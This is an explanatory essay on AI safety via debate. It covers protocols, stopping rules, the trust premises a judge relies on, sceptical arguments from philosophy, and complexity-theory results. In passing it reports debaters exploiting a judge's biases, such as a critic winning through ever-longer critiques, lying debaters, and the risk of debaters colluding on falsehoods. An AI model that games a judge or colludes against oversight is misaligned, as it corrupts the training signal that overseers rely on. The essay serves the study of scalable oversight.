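# Can a debate between AI systems end without premises accepted on trust?

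## How a debate between AI systems is run, judged and ended

In AI safety, debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions the supervisor could not answer alone. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, and the judge picks a winner. Developers use the verdict to train the two systems, or to check an answer before relying on it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set out the idea, and most later work builds on it.

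In machine learning, "debate" can also mean that several models discuss a problem and take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) rightly distinguishes this practice from debate before a judge. Models that only discuss and vote have no judge to persuade, so the question of what a judge should believe does not arise.

### Why have two systems argue

Developers often train AI systems on human approval, by having people rate what a system did. Irving and colleagues asked how far that can go. People can label photographs themselves, so a system can simply copy them. Hardly anyone could steer a simulated robot through a backflip joint by joint, but anyone can see whether it landed one. People cannot assess some work even when it is in front of them, such as a very long proof with one subtle flaw, and training on approval then rewards whatever looks right. *Writeup*,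 an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of OpenAI's research on debate in late 2019, gives the example of a hired physicist who is paid by how good the answers look to a layperson, which encourages lazy and incorrect answers.

Another AI system could help by pointing out flaws. But the criticism may have a flaw that the person misses, and so may the reply to the criticism. Debate lets the exchange continue until it reaches something the person can decide. The method then depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They offered it as a hypothesis to test in each setting. The plain-language announcement, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares the judge to a jury that hears expert witnesses.

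### The rules

The basic game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and names the winner.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses (a "zero-sum" reward).

Under these rules, each debater picks its own answer, and both may pick the same one, so neither has to lie. Experimenters usually assign sides, however, because they want to know whether an honest debater, which defends the correct answer and says only what it believes is true, can beat a determined liar. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer, true or false, without an opponent.

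Debaters are trained by self-play, the technique behind the strongest Go programs. One model repeatedly argues both sides, and training reinforces whatever wins. After training, users can ask a question and take the model's answer without a debate, so a verdict matters mostly for its effect on training. The judge's random errors roughly cancel out over many debates, but systematic errors, which recur in the same direction, do not, and debaters will learn to exploit them.

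Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Google's Gemini model this way on competition-style mathematics problems. Debater A writes a solution, debater B writes a critique, and in some runs A adds a rebuttal. A weaker model, which stays unchanged during training, votes eight times on whether A's final answer is right. If six votes go to A, A receives a reward of 0.75 and B 0.25. The researchers capped critiques at between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without a cap, B wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. This is a mild case of manipulation, which means winning the verdict, or changing what else the judge believes, by means that do not depend on what is true.

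### A ledger of a million entries

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with a dispute over how many prime numbers lie below a very large number. A ledger example needs less mathematics. Suppose a company wants the total of a ledger with 1,000,000 entries. The judge can add two numbers and look up an entry, but has no time to read the whole ledger.

Debater A states a total of £48,219,300, which is £9,000 more than the true figure of £48,210,300, and B disputes it. A must now give a subtotal for each half of the ledger. It gives £24,100,000 for entries 1 to 500,000 and £24,119,300 for the rest. The judge checks that the two add up to A's total. If they didn't, A would lose immediately. But if the total is false and the subtotals add up to it, at least one subtotal is false too. B, which has added up the entries itself, picks the later half. A splits that half in two, B picks again,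 and so on. After 20 halvings a single entry remains, since 2 multiplied by itself 20 times is a little over a million. A claims that this entry, number 731,204, records £9,400. The judge looks it up, finds £400 and rules for B.

The judge has done twenty additions and read one line. The claim about entry 731,204 is the final claim, meaning the small claim that ends a chain of challenges and that the judge decides directly. A would still have lost if it had spread the £9,000 over thousands of entries, a pound or two in each, because B needs to follow only one false figure down to a single entry. A truthful A would win whichever halves B picked, because the last entry would match what A had said. Irving and colleagues proved that, in an idealised model where the debaters have unlimited computing power, such games let a judge settle questions far harder than any it could check alone.

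### When to stop

The ledger debate stops when there is nothing left to divide. Most arguments have a less obvious end, so designers have come up with several rules for when to stop.

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds, which Kenton and colleagues used. With too few rounds, the judge may have to guess. If the ledger debate ended after ten halvings, for example, the judge would have only a subtotal for 977 entries to go on. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, prove a similar result for a toy debate in which each statement reveals one feature of the world. A debate of N rounds gets the right answer whenever that answer depends on at most N features, but it can go badly wrong when the answer depends on more.

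A debate can instead run until it reaches a claim that the judge can decide. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that has written a large change to a program and a reviewing system that disputes the change. The reviewer says that one function returns a wrong value. The argument moves to a library that the function calls, then to the library's documentation, and finally to which version of the library the company runs. A person can look that up without understanding the program.

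It is harder to say when a claim is simple enough. Irving and colleagues let the debate continue until one debater sees nothing more it could say to change the judge's mind, and resigns. They do not rely on the judge's confidence, because the judge may be missing a fact. In their example, the debate is about where to go on holiday. A proposes Alaska and B proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. A objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and B answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure of Bali after B's proposal and sure of Alaska after A's objection.

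*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate that ends after at most one challenge. A writes out all of its work, B may object to one step, and the judge checks only that step. In the ledger example, A would write a running total beside every entry, and B would point to a line where the total goes wrong. If B doesn't object, A's answer stands. In ordinary use, no human checks the debate, and users trust A's output as long as B raises no objection.

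Other designs let the judge decide when to end the debate, as in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), where people debated questions about short stories that the judge had not read. Each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score, which gave the judge a reason to stop once another round seemed unlikely to help. Judges sometimes stopped too early. In 33% of their mistakes, they had ended the debate after one round or right after changing their minds, so the debaters never got to answer the judge's final reasoning.

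A debate can also end in abstention, with no verdict for either side. Kovařík and Carey suggest that a judge might have the option of ignoring suspicious or uninformative debates. Irving and colleagues describe a similar option, in which a debater may claim that nobody can settle the question in the time available, and wins if it can defend that claim. They also recognize that debate is useless if this claim always wins.

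A debate can follow any of these rules and still reach a wrong answer. Kovařík and Carey define a termination condition, which sets when the debate stops, separately from the "debate error", which measures how far the winning answer is from the truth. In the ledger example, one mistake by B is enough to produce a wrong result. If B picks the half without the false entry in the seventh round, A can tell the truth from then on, the last entry matches, and A wins with a total that is £9,000 too high. A judge's settled opinion is also weak evidence that the answer is right, since people can become firmly convinced of a falsehood. Experiments are needed to find out how often judges end up right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) sensibly records what each judge believed beforehand, so that debate gets no credit for what the judge already knew.

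### What the judge takes on trust

Even a correct verdict depends on premises that the judge accepts without proving or checking them within the debate. These premises are of four kinds: facts, inference, concessions and the conditions of the debate.

The judge reads £400 at line 731,204 and accepts the entry as recorded. The debate never tests whether the company really paid £400. Debates need some facts that are accepted in this way. As Irving and colleagues remark, nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. In the short-story debates of Michael and colleagues, certified word-for-word quotations served as the accepted facts. The judge also has to read the line correctly. Theorists usually assume this by including a human-judgement oracle in their models. The oracle returns a person's answer to a small question, and the proof treats that answer as correct,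 or as correct on average.

The judge also relies on a rule of inference, that the subtotals of two halves add up to the total. This is uncontroversial if the halves cover every entry exactly once. In other subjects, the rule is easier to dispute. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine an AI system that defends a statistical assumption on the ground that most correct published papers support it. In their scheme, all parties agree on this rule before the debate begins. The debaters can then dispute any single paper, but not whether counting papers is the right way to decide. Rules of inference also differ in how much a small mistake matters. One wrong entry changes the ledger's total, but misjudging one paper out of 99 does not overturn a two-thirds majority. Theorists call this second property stability, meaning that small errors in the estimates for the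 subclaims do not change the answer to the main question.

Concessions, which are claims that the opponent could have challenged and did not, cover nearly all of the ledger. In every round B disputes one half and concedes the other, so by the end the judge has accepted subtotals for 999,999 entries without looking at any of those entries. If the last entry matches, the judge accepts A's total on the basis of those subtotals. If it doesn't match, A loses because it made a false statement, but the total could still be right if A made an offsetting mistake in a half that B conceded.

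B's silence about a claim counts as evidence for it because B is rewarded for exposing falsehoods and would lose the game by passing one up. Irving and colleagues reason this way about a contest in which each debater may reveal only one pixel of a hidden picture. If A lies about the colour of a pixel, B can reveal that pixel and win, so if B reveals nothing, it is admitting that A told the truth. Barnes and colleagues instruct the judge to assume that an objection a debater leaves unanswered is probably sound, and that claims which drew no objection have no obvious flaw.

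All of this depends on B being able to find the error. With a ledger this is easy, since a computer can add a million numbers in a moment. But if B had to guess which half contained the error at each step, it would find a single false entry in a million only about once in a million debates. Li and colleagues point out that the original scheme requires B to work out which part of A's answer is false, and that this can take far more computation than producing the parts did. The extreme case is the obfuscated argument, a long argument known to be wrong somewhere, in which no debater can say which step is false.

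B must also be willing to look for A's errors, and the zero-sum reward should ensure this. Irving and colleagues warn against rewarding both debaters for seeming honest, because the two could then agree on the same lies. They also want the debaters evenly matched, since a much stronger A might lie in ways that B cannot refute, and they propose using the same model on both sides. The judge of the ledger debate can observe almost none of this, because the judge sees the same twenty additions and one entry whether B searched hard or barely tried.

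So can a debate between AI systems end without premises accepted on trust, and if it cannot, which premises may a judge reasonably accept? There are five main views:

- Every debate must accept something unproved, because any reason offered for a premise is one more premise that somebody could question.
- A few claims that the judge can check are enough, because a well-designed debate makes the whole answer depend on them.
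- A premise may stand until someone challenges it, so long as the opponent has the means and the motive to do so.
- A debate should end undecided when nobody can find the false step, since any verdict would then be a guess.
- The trust only moves to the judge and the training, so a debate that seems to need no unproved premises still relies on a judge who decides well and on debaters whose training made them try.

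## The argument that every debate must accept something unproved

The first view starts from the observation that a debater can support a claim only by making another claim, and the judge can ask for support for that one too. It seems to follow that a verdict always depends on something from outside the debate. Debates could still be useful, and some unproved premises could still be better than others.

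### Agrippa's trilemma

Sextus Empiricus, a Greek physician and sceptic who wrote around 200 CE, recorded the classical version of the argument in his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*. The ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius credits it to an earlier sceptic, Agrippa. Suppose someone makes a claim and a critic asks for a reason, then for a reason for that reason, and so on. Either the reasons never end, or they lead back to a claim the speaker has already made, or the speaker stops at a claim without supporting it. Sextus held that none of these outcomes establishes the original claim, and recommended suspending judgement.

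Each outcome can occur in the ledger dispute if the judge cannot open the ledger. Suppose debater A says that entry 731,204 records £400, and the judge asks why anyone should believe it. A could cite the invoice, then a delivery note to support the invoice, then the driver's log to support the note. If the debate has a fixed number of rounds, it ends with a document that nothing supports. A could also argue in a circle by saying that the ledger is accurate because it matches the bank statement, and that the bank statement is genuine because it matches the ledger. B can point out that the argument is circular, but that doesn't show that the entry is wrong. Or the judge could accept the invoice as genuine without further support and decide on that basis.

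The problem is harder to avoid in a debate than in ordinary conversation, because B earns its reward by defeating A and loses nothing by asking "why?" If every unanswered "why?" counted against A, B would never have to resign under the stopping rule that Irving and colleagues proposed, and it would beat true answers as easily as false ones. Designers therefore have to let A leave some questions unanswered, for example by letting a premise stand until B gives a specific reason to doubt it. B might also agree that the invoice is genuine. The judge would then need a reason to think that two AI systems would not agree on a falsehood, and could ask what supports that reason.

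### Why a rule cannot be one more premise

Suppose the judge accepts every fact that A puts forward. The judge could still refuse to draw A's conclusion, like the Tortoise in Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (*Mind*, 1895), who grants every premise of an argument but won't draw the conclusion.

Achilles and the Tortoise are discussing a step from Euclid. Its premises are that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. Its conclusion is that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts both premises and challenges Achilles to make it accept the conclusion. Achilles asks it to grant that if the two premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise grants this and has Achilles write it down as a third premise, but still does not accept the conclusion. So Achilles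 adds a fourth premise, that if all three are true, the conclusion must be true. When he protests that logic now forces the Tortoise to accept the conclusion, it replies that "whatever Logic is good enough to tell me is worth writing down", and he has to add a fifth. Months later he is still writing, and by the Tortoise's count they have reached step 1,001.

Carroll did not explain the moral. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, an introduction to the dialogue, Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report that nobody replied to it in his lifetime, although a logical puzzle he had published a year earlier drew responses at once. Philosophers have since discussed the dialogue widely. On the usual reading, Achilles goes wrong by treating a rule of inference as another premise. Following a rule is different from accepting a premise, and a person who accepts any number of premises must still follow a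 rule to draw a conclusion.

A judge could get stuck in the same way. Suppose the judge accepts that the first half of the ledger totals £24,100,000 and the second half £24,110,300, but asks why the whole should total £48,210,300. A can reply that a ledger's total is the sum of its halves. Accepting this claim doesn't bring the judge any closer to a verdict unless the judge also adds the two numbers. Agreeing on the rules in advance, as Li and colleagues propose, prevents later arguments about them, but the judge still has to apply them. Developers can write "add the two subtotals" into an AI judge's instructions, but the AI still has to do the addition, and a further instruction to follow the instructions wouldn't help.

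Following a rule is a skill, so Carroll's dialogue does not reveal any unproved *claim* that the judge has to accept. But the verdict still depends on that skill, and the debate cannot fully check it. If the judge adds badly, B can say so, but B's explanation only helps a judge who can follow it. Debaters can dispute any particular rule, for instance by pointing out that the two halves overlap and count some entries twice, but they can't dispute every rule at once, because the judge has to use some rules to assess the dispute.

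### Two worlds the judge cannot tell apart

The trouble with debating a hidden coin flip arises for any question about facts that the judge has no way to observe.

Two possible worlds differ in only one ledger entry. In the first, entry 731,204 records £400 and the ledger totals £48,210,300. In the second, the entry records £9,400 and the total is £48,219,300. Debater A argues for the higher total and debater B for the lower one. Both can read the ledger, but the judge sees only what they write.

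1. In either world, A can write that the entry records £9,400, and B can write that it records £400. Whatever else a debater could write in one world, it could also write in the other.
2. The judge sees only the writing, so the same exchange leads to the same verdict, and to the same rewards, in both worlds.
3. The debaters are therefore playing the same game in both worlds, and a strategy that is best in one is best in the other.
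4. If both debaters play as well as possible, A's chance of winning is the same in both worlds. But A deserves to win only in the second. A judge who always rules for B is right in the first world and wrong in the second.

The last step uses a standard result about zero-sum games, that each player's expected reward is the same in every equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player would gain by switching alone). It also covers judges who sometimes guess. If A wins 30% of the time, the judge is right 70% of the time in the first world and 30% in the second. When the two worlds are equally likely, the judge does no better than a coin toss.

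Under the original rules, debaters choose their own answers, and both might happen to state the true total. But any answer that is best for them in the first world is also best in the second, so the rewards cannot make the true answer best in both.

This result follows from Kovařík and Carey's definition of a debate, though they do not state it. In their model, the rewards depend on the dialogue and on the outcome of one experiment, from which the judge learns something about the world directly. Without the experiment, the rewards depend only on the dialogue, as in step 2. Their analysis also depends on the experiment. In their toy debate about features of the world, they assume that debaters never lie about a feature, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could test it. That reason no longer applies if the judge cannot open the ledger.

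The closest published statement is in *Debate is efficient with your time* by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026). They study yes-or-no questions about a string of binary digits, where the judge may read some of the string and some of the debate. If the right answer depends on every digit, they point out, then the judge's rule for deciding must depend on every digit too. The judge may read very few digits in any one debate, but must read each digit in at least one possible debate. In the ledger case, if the judge could open every line except number 731,204, A could put the whole £9,000 there.

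Judges usually know something about the question before the debate starts. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, consider a judge who already has some evidence and hears two debaters with opposite goals, who can send any message without penalty. They treat this as what economists call "cheap talk", which can have a "babbling" equilibrium, where the messages carry no information. They claim that such an equilibrium exists whatever method the judge uses, so in the worst case the judge decides no better than with the original evidence alone. Their appendix asserts the main step without proving it, but the two-worlds argument can supply the proof. Whenever the judge starts with the same evidence, the debaters face the same game whichever answer is correct, so they can play the same way in every such case.

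Chen and colleagues add that the argument is compatible with experiments in which debates helped the judge, because those debates may not meet its assumptions. In the short-story debates of Michael and colleagues, for example, a debater could produce a certified quotation only if the words were in the story. The debaters therefore could not make the same statements regardless of the story's contents, so step 1 did not hold.

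### What the argument leaves open

The argument does not apply to purely mathematical questions in the same way. The dispute about prime numbers that Irving and colleagues describe proceeds by halving, like the ledger debate, until one number is left, and the judge then tests whether that number is prime. The judge needs no ledger, and the right answer cannot differ between possible worlds, since there are 168 primes below 1,000 in all of them. A judge who could not test for primality would have to take the debaters' word, but one who can calculate can check the answer independently. Carroll's point still holds, because calculating means following rules.

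The argument also relies on the debaters being able to say the same things in both worlds. Suppose the company's auditor attaches a digital signature to the true total, and nobody else can forge it. Then only the debater defending the true total can show the judge a valid signature for its total, and the judge can decide correctly without opening the ledger. But the judge has to accept that the signature belongs to the auditor, that the auditor was honest, and that forging it is too hard for an AI system. Training that had made one debater unwilling to lie would also make the debaters behave differently in the two worlds, but the judge would have to trust that training.

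The argument also doesn't settle how much the judge has to accept. Economists have studied this question in settings such as trials and lobbying, where interested parties try to influence someone who knows less than they do. In *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, Lipman and Seppi (1992) show that all the relevant information can come out even when the parties can prove very little of what they say. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) find that "surprisingly little provability" is needed if the decision maker knows that the speakers want different decisions, because someone then always has an incentive to correct a mistaken conclusion. The original ledger debate worked this way, with the judge opening a single line. How much the judge can check matters less than whether the judge can check the point in dispute.

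Even a direct check relies on premises. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) study a person who reviews the claims of a single AI system, with no opposing debater. In their example, a conference organiser wants to know whether a schedule has any clashes. If the schedule has to meet 200 requirements and breaks one, checking one at random has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the problem. They count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim however the AI system responds, which rules out questions that merely ask for clarification. But their proofs take the chance of detection as given, and whoever uses the method has to justify it. The organiser has to accept that the choice was random and that the room records are correct.

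### Whether coherence or endless reasons can help

Coherentists think the trilemma rests on the mistaken assumption that each belief needs support from an earlier one in a line. They hold that beliefs can support one another, like the entries in a crossword, and that a person is justified in holding a belief if it fits well with their other beliefs. A judge could apply this by choosing the debater whose account is more coherent.

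Checking whether a debater's claims are consistent is often a good way to catch a liar. Kovařík and Carey describe a debate over whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, where the judge can inspect only one pixel. One debater says a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says it is a collar on a white cat. Each claim commits the debater to further claims, and if one debater eventually contradicts itself, the judge can rule against it without looking at the picture. Kovařík and Carey expect consistency to favour debaters who describe the world accurately, since true claims cannot contradict one another.

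But a careful liar can also be consistent, especially one with a computer's memory. To make its false ledger coherent, A has to change one entry and the twenty or so subtotals and totals that include it. The judge then hears about two ledgers that both add up. Critics of coherentism have long made the same objection, that many different systems of belief can be coherent but at most one can be true. Laurence BonJour, who defended coherentism in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), replied that a justified system must also give weight to observations, which arise without the believer choosing them. That requirement is sensible, but to meet it the judge would have to open the ledger.

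Agreement between separate sources can also help. Suppose two witnesses each have a 60% chance of giving the right answer to a yes-or-no question, make their mistakes independently, and both say yes. If yes and no were equally likely at the start, the chance that yes is right rises to 69%. But if each witness is right only 50% of the time, their agreement leaves the chance at 50%. Coherence can therefore strengthen evidence only if that evidence already has some credibility. Treating two debaters as independent witnesses is also risky if both are copies of one model.

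Infinitists accept the endless series of reasons. Peter Klein, the best-known defender of this view, agrees with Sextus that arguing in a circle or stopping arbitrarily can't justify a claim. He doesn't require anyone to recite infinitely many reasons, only that a further reason be available whenever someone asks for one. Each reason given adds to the justification, which always remains provisional. This may fairly describe how inquiry works over centuries, but a judge has to decide after a limited number of rounds. A later judge might reverse the verdict, but meanwhile developers use it to train the debaters. A debater can also give endless reasons for a false claim, so the judge can't treat a ready supply of reasons as a sign of truth.

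Hearing more reasons, even true ones, may not bring the judge closer to the answer. In an example from Kovařík and Carey, the judge must decide whether the number of faulty machines among eleven is odd or even, when each machine is as likely to be faulty as not. After learning the condition of ten machines, the judge still has a 50% chance of being right, the same as at the start. A judge who wrongly expects faults to be rare may do worse. If all eleven machines are faulty, each new report reverses this judge's opinion, and the judge feels confident every time.

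In other cases, stopping early does little harm. Kovařík and Carey also analyse a debate in which each feature of the world can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before, and each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature. If answers run from 0 to 1 and the debaters argue as well as possible, the error is at most 1/32 after 25 rounds and 1/1,024 after 100, even though the judge never hears the whole series of arguments.

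Carroll's dialogue opens with a similar contrast. Achilles has caught the Tortoise even though the course had infinitely many distances, because each was shorter than the last. The Tortoise then offers him a course on which each distance is longer. To stop safely, a judge needs to know that the remaining reasons are small enough to ignore. The reasons heard so far cannot guarantee this, so the judge must get a limit on the rest from elsewhere. In Kovařík and Carey's debate, the limit is an assumption about how the answer depends on the world, which the judge accepts before the first argument.

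## The view that a few claims the judge can check are enough

Designers of debates can grant that a judge has to take something on trust, but reply that it can be small, easy to check and close to what the judge already knows, even when the question is far beyond the judge. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof that runs to thousands of pages, in a field the judge has never studied. One debater says that a lemma on page 1,729 is wrong, the other defends it with a theorem and a definition, and the judge doesn't know what most of the words mean. The debaters continue until they disagree about a single inference. For example, they agree that a certain construction is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. They disagree only about whether the construction is therefore unique, and a judge who doesn't know what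 a functor is can still see that this follows.

### What perfect debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues studied what a judge could settle with different amounts of help by replacing the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time. The running time of such a program grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, which computer scientists treat as a rough definition of a manageable amount of work.

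Without debaters, the judge can answer only questions it can work out for itself, a class that computer scientists call P. If one AI system may propose an answer with supporting evidence, the judge can also handle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, a class called NP. For example, finding a way to seat 200 wedding guests so that no two enemies share a table may take a very long search, but anyone can check a proposed plan. If two debaters, A and B, speak once each, A wins if it can make a statement to which B has no good reply. With a third turn, A needs an opening statement that leaves it with an answer to whatever B replies, and each further turn adds another such condition. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE.

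PSPACE contains the problems that a computer could solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it took. Examples include perfect play at Go with a limit on the number of turns, and counting a huge collection of objects when each object is easy to recognise. Another is predicting the state of a simulated physical system after an enormous number of steps, provided that a short description captures the state at any moment. A simulation of 2 to the power of 60 steps, about a billion billion, would take a computer decades at a billion steps a second. In a debate, A states where the system ends up and where it stood halfway, and B picks the half it thinks is false, as in the ledger debate. After 60 halvings, the debaters disagree about only one step, which the judge can compute.

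This theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which for many of these problems would take more computing power than anyone will ever have. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and do not expect trained systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They conclude only that a judge's limited ability need not limit the debaters. The halving method also fails if the simulation involves chance, because the debaters then have no single true halfway state to argue about.

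They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program trained to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels. On its own, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. Then two debaters that could see the whole picture took turns revealing six pixels in total, one arguing for the correct digit and the other trying to mislead the judge. The honest debater won on 74.4% of the pictures when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. It won on 88.9% when the liar had to name its false digit in advance and the judge only compared the two claims. Only the 74.4% figure compares directly with the 59.4%, since in both cases the judge was choosing among ten digits.

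The liar succeeded mostly by claiming that a digit was an 8 or a 9, for instance that a 5 was an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect the cause was a rule that let debaters reveal only pixels with some white in them. The rule prevented an honest debater from refuting the 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 has a stroke. A few checkable facts are enough only if they include the ones that would expose the lie.

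### Checking one step of a long computation

The assumption of unlimited computing power matters most for the honest debater. If an honest debater can win only by searching through every possible argument, training will not produce honest debaters. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, therefore requires both the judge and the honest debater to work within limits, which is why the method is called doubly efficient. The dishonest debater may still have unlimited computing power. If a question takes T steps to solve, the honest debater needs a number of steps proportional to T log T, so arguing for the right answer takes little more computation than finding it.

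In return, the method covers fewer questions. The AI system must be able to write out its reasoning so fully that people could check all of it given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have in mind tasks like drafting a long contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and paying experts to read every draft would be too expensive. In the simplest version, the judge looks only at the one step that B disputes. A rule called cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano had introduced earlier, lets the judge skip the rest. It also lets the participants question separate copies of a debater that cannot see each other's answers, which makes lying harder because those answers have to be consistent.

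Brown-Cohen and colleagues also explain why they need two debaters. When a question has a precise mathematical definition, a judge can often verify the work of a single untrusted system. The main theorems behind this no longer hold when some steps depend on a source that the judge can only ask for answers, such as human judgement. Competition between two debaters makes up for the loss of those theorems.

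People also disagree with one another, so the full version treats the human-judgement oracle as random: each query goes to a randomly chosen person. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The plan is to collect the published studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine what remains. A carries out the plan, and the debate runs as follows:

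1. At each step, A states the probability that a random person would say yes. For one study, A might say that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it.
2. The debaters draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is 0.75 or less, the study counts as flawed from then on. Each debater gets half of the draw from a separate copy of its opponent, so neither can rig it.
3. B either lets the step stand or stops the debate.
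4. If B stops the debate, the judge puts this one question to many people. A wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75%, and B wins if it isn't.
5. If B never stops the debate, the outcome of the last step is the verdict.

The honest debater has at least a 60% chance of winning, whatever the liar does. The judge can raise the chance of a correct result by repeating the debate and accepting the majority result. By a standard approximation, about 130 repetitions bring that chance to 99%.

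#### How much small errors may matter

The guarantee depends on how stable the procedure is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a procedure K-Lipschitz if small changes in the oracle's probabilities change the probability of a final yes by at most K times as much. For example, if every answer's probability shifts by up to one percentage point, the probability of a final yes can shift by at most K points.

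Suppose a procedure uses the answers to 1,000 questions. If it returns one answer at random, K is about 1, because errors do not build up. If it returns yes only when all 1,000 answers are yes, small errors build up quickly. Lowering each answer's chance of being yes from 100% to 99.9% lowers the result's chance from 100% to 37%. The second drop is more than 600 times as large as the first, so K is above 600. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the procedure returns whether the number of yes answers is odd. They doubt that such a question means much when the answers come from fallible people, since one mistaken person reverses the result.

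K also determines how many people the judge has to ask. The proof sets d to 150 times K, rounded up, and the judge collects 192 × d² × log 100 answers. The logarithm is natural, because the error bounds in the proof hold as stated only with that base. For K = 1, the total is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million answers to a single question. For K = 10, it is about two billion.

The number of answers the judge needs does not grow with the length of the computation, so 19.9 million would be enough for a plan with a hundred steps or a trillion. That is remarkable in theory, but no developer could collect so many. The judge needs so many because A's estimate has to be extremely accurate. With K = 1, A's figure of 75% passes only if the observed share is between about 74.8% and 75.2%, whereas an ordinary poll of a thousand people can be off by three points.

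Brown-Cohen and colleagues were not trying to keep the constants small. Using Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper textbook bound on sampling error, would alone cut the total to about 3.3 million. They also released a computer-checkable version of the proof, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, and they tell readers who are unsure about the constants to trust it. In practice, developers could probably ask a handful of people per debate and let the random errors cancel out over many debates, but the theorem does not cover that.

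### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* measures the judge's effort in bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the "debate query complexity" of a yes-or-no question as the fewest bits a judge must read, from the input and the debate together, to be sure of the right answer when the honest debater plays well. The debate can be any length.

Suppose a circuit can compute the answer. A circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which takes in two bits and puts out one. A writes down the output of every gate, and B names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's name, its two inputs and the output A claimed for it, and checks whether that output follows from the inputs. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads log₂(s) + 3 bits. With a million gates, that is 20 bits for the name and three for the inputs and output, or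 23 in total.

The judge can't do much better. Each bit the judge reads can determine where to look next, so a judge who reads k bits can reach fewer than 2 to the power of k places across all the ways the debate might go. If the right answer depends on all of a million input bits, the judge must be able to reach each of them, which requires reading at least 20 bits. Tossing coins hardly helps, because a judge who may be wrong a third of the time still has to read at least log(n) − 3 bits of an n-bit input, or about 17 for a million. The proof takes two inputs that differ in one bit and constructs a single exchange that fits both, like the two ledgers that a judge cannot tell apart.

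The main theorem is that the questions a judge can settle by reading O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. Here O(log n) means that the number of bits grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. PSPACE/poly is a slightly larger class than PSPACE, in which the solver also gets a polynomial amount of advice that depends only on the question's length. The key to the proof is having A write out each step of the reasoning that the judge would otherwise do after reading the whole debate, while B points to any step that is wrong.

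Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the judge needs only around 20 queries to an input of a million bits, however hard the question is. This is a little optimistic, because 20 is the lower limit and their upper limit grows with the size of the program that the judge would otherwise have to run. For a program with a trillion gates, the upper limit is 43 bits. That is still very little to read, but the proof again gives both debaters unlimited computing power. It is an open question how the numbers change when the debaters have limits, or when some steps require human judgement.

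### Picking a subclaim at random

In these protocols, B has to know which step is wrong. Li and colleagues propose a protocol that doesn't require this. A splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. B first works out how easily errors in the subclaims could overturn A's conclusion. If they could do so too easily, A loses at once. Otherwise, B picks a subclaim at random and A splits it in turn. After a fixed number of levels, a person decides whether the final claim is true.

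In their example, a majority of the published papers decides the matter. Suppose A says that 66 out of 99 papers support its claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so A has misdescribed at least 17 of the 66, and a random pick from the 66 has at least about a 26% chance of finding one of these. If A had said that 50 papers support the claim, a single error would be enough to make it false, and a random pick might have only a 2% chance of finding that error. A debate can rule out arguments of the second kind. This seems reasonable, since people often misjudge papers, and an argument that fails if one paper out of 50 is wrong should not persuade anyone.

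Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity, ρ. B gives each subclaim a weight, so that the weights add up to at least 1 across any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion, and ρ is the smallest possible total weight. When B picks subclaims in proportion to these weights, the chance of picking an error is at least 1/ρ. With 66 papers out of 99, each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is about 3.9. With 50 out of 99, ρ is 50.

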